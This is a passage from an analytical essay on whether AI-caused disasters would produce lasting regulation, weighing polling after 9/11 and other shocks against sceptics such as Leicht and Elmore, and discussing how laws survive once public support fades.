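- After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already had the expertise and authority to act, and lasting banking reforms followed.
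- The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little international regulation resulted.
- COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Disputes over its origin, weak institutions and national rivalry prevented robust international reform.

Chatham House warns that such policy windows close as attention moves on. After 9/11, the share of Americans naming terrorism as the most important problem fell by more than half within about fifteen months. Support for particular measures, such as airport checks, followed this pattern less closely. Public approval of government controls may therefore last long after public attention has faded.

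### The sceptics

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions a disaster must meet to bring an effective response. It must be likely to happen, come early enough, and be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must also attribute it to AI and turn against AI development, and a suitable policy must be ready. An AI-made pandemic would meet these conditions poorly, because its origin would be uncertain and governments would want AI to help develop treatments. After a cyberattack, companies would argue that defenders needed better AI.

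An attack may not have to be a surprise to shift public opinion. In polling, a British attack in 2019 shifted opinion on security almost as much as one in 2017, even though it followed years of similar attacks. The condition about blame is harder to dismiss, because no post-9/11 poll tested a case in which the industry responsible also sold the most plausible defence.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht expects investigators to identify AI's role only after the opportunity for political action has passed. He also argues that near misses attract too little attention to matter, and that the first big shock locks in political positions, so later shocks have less effect.

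The evidence on near misses is mixed. The failed Christmas Day bombing of 2009 killed nobody, but Americans were more willing afterwards to put investigating threats ahead of privacy. The AI break-ins of 2026 had no comparable effect on views about the pace of AI. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too fast was 63% in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and almost the same in late September.

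Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, offers a possible reason for the difference. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she says a disaster moves people to act only if they already understand what it would mean and can see what to do next. Otherwise she expects "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy". She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. Hospitals first blame power cuts or faulty software, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause.

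By 2009 Americans had spent eight years learning what a bomb on an airliner meant, but few had any experience to help them interpret AI agents breaking into a company. The reaction to the London bombings also fits Elmore's account, since support for restrictions rose clearly only after the first week, when newspapers had begun to discuss policy. But preparation can't always be necessary, because fear surged on the night of 11 September.

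Leicht's claim that only the first shock counts does not fit public opinion well. Support for surveillance rose again after several later attacks, and party positions on surveillance even reversed. He may still be right about politicians and lobbyists, whose commitments these polls did not measure.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 essay accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers what might happen if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better defences. The essay notes that COVID-19 did not end research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite suspicions of a laboratory leak. But it also cites the invasion of Iraq as a hopeful precedent, because officials who already wanted a war used 9/11 to justify it, even though Iraq had not carried out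 the attacks. Prepared politicians might similarly use a limited AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

Polls from 2002 partly support this, since most Americans wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had helped the 9/11 terrorists. A determined government can evidently benefit when the public is mistaken about who was responsible, so uncertainty about AI's role would not necessarily protect the industry. It could equally lead the public to back the wrong measure.

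Other sceptics doubt that alarm would change the minds or incentives of the people who matter. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which people sceptical of AI extinction risk put that risk at 0.10%, and would raise it only to 0.25% after AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. This is weak evidence about public support, because someone can want model testing to prevent another massacre without expecting human extinction.

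*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 game theory paper, models developers who choose between leading and following in a race to build highly capable AI. If a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, that harm doesn't affect which position a developer prefers, so learning that it would be worse does little to slow the race. The exception is a disaster severe enough to bring in outside rules, such as liability, that change the payoffs. Public support would matter mainly by making such rules possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cautions that greater concern does not necessarily change policy, but it also says expert alarm helped create government AI safety institutes.

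### Public backing and the survival of a law

The two main laws of 2001 took effect 45 and 69 days after the attacks, before Gallup asked its first trade-off question. The best measure of declining willingness therefore has no data for the period when Congress acted. A four-month window would have been long enough to pass both laws.

Fast legislation favours groups that already have a proposal. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, draws on political scientist John Kingdon's model of policy change, in which groups with well-developed proposals have the most influence during brief, unpredictable windows. The House passed the Patriot Act one day after it was introduced. To license AI developers, legislators would have to decide which models to cover, what tests to set and who should run them, and they could hardly settle these questions from nothing in a few weeks.

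A law can also pass after the surge in public support has ended. Clinton signed his counterterrorism law a year after the Oklahoma City bombing, when the share of Americans who thought sacrifices were necessary had fallen to about a third. Whether a disaster leads to regulation also depends on more than its size. *AI risks are here*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports a panel speaker's view that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the combination of shocks also help determine which events lead to regulation.

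A law needs much less public enthusiasm to stay in force than to pass. AI Impacts, a research group, says that policies adopted after such events shape an industry for decades. Airport passengers had to remove their shoes until 2025, although many people considered the rule useless. Chatham House argues that reforms last when enough people inside and outside government have a reason to maintain them. Companies that had already paid to comply with an AI testing agency's requirements could have such a reason to support it.

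If the controls expired after two years, a renewal vote would depend almost entirely on the floor of support beneath the surge, because with a half-life of 3 to 5 months, less than 1 point of a 25-point surge would remain. Mandatory testing could pass that vote at present levels of support. Monitoring of conversations would have to be renewed with only minority support, and Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026 when Congress could not agree on renewal, shows how uncertain that can be.
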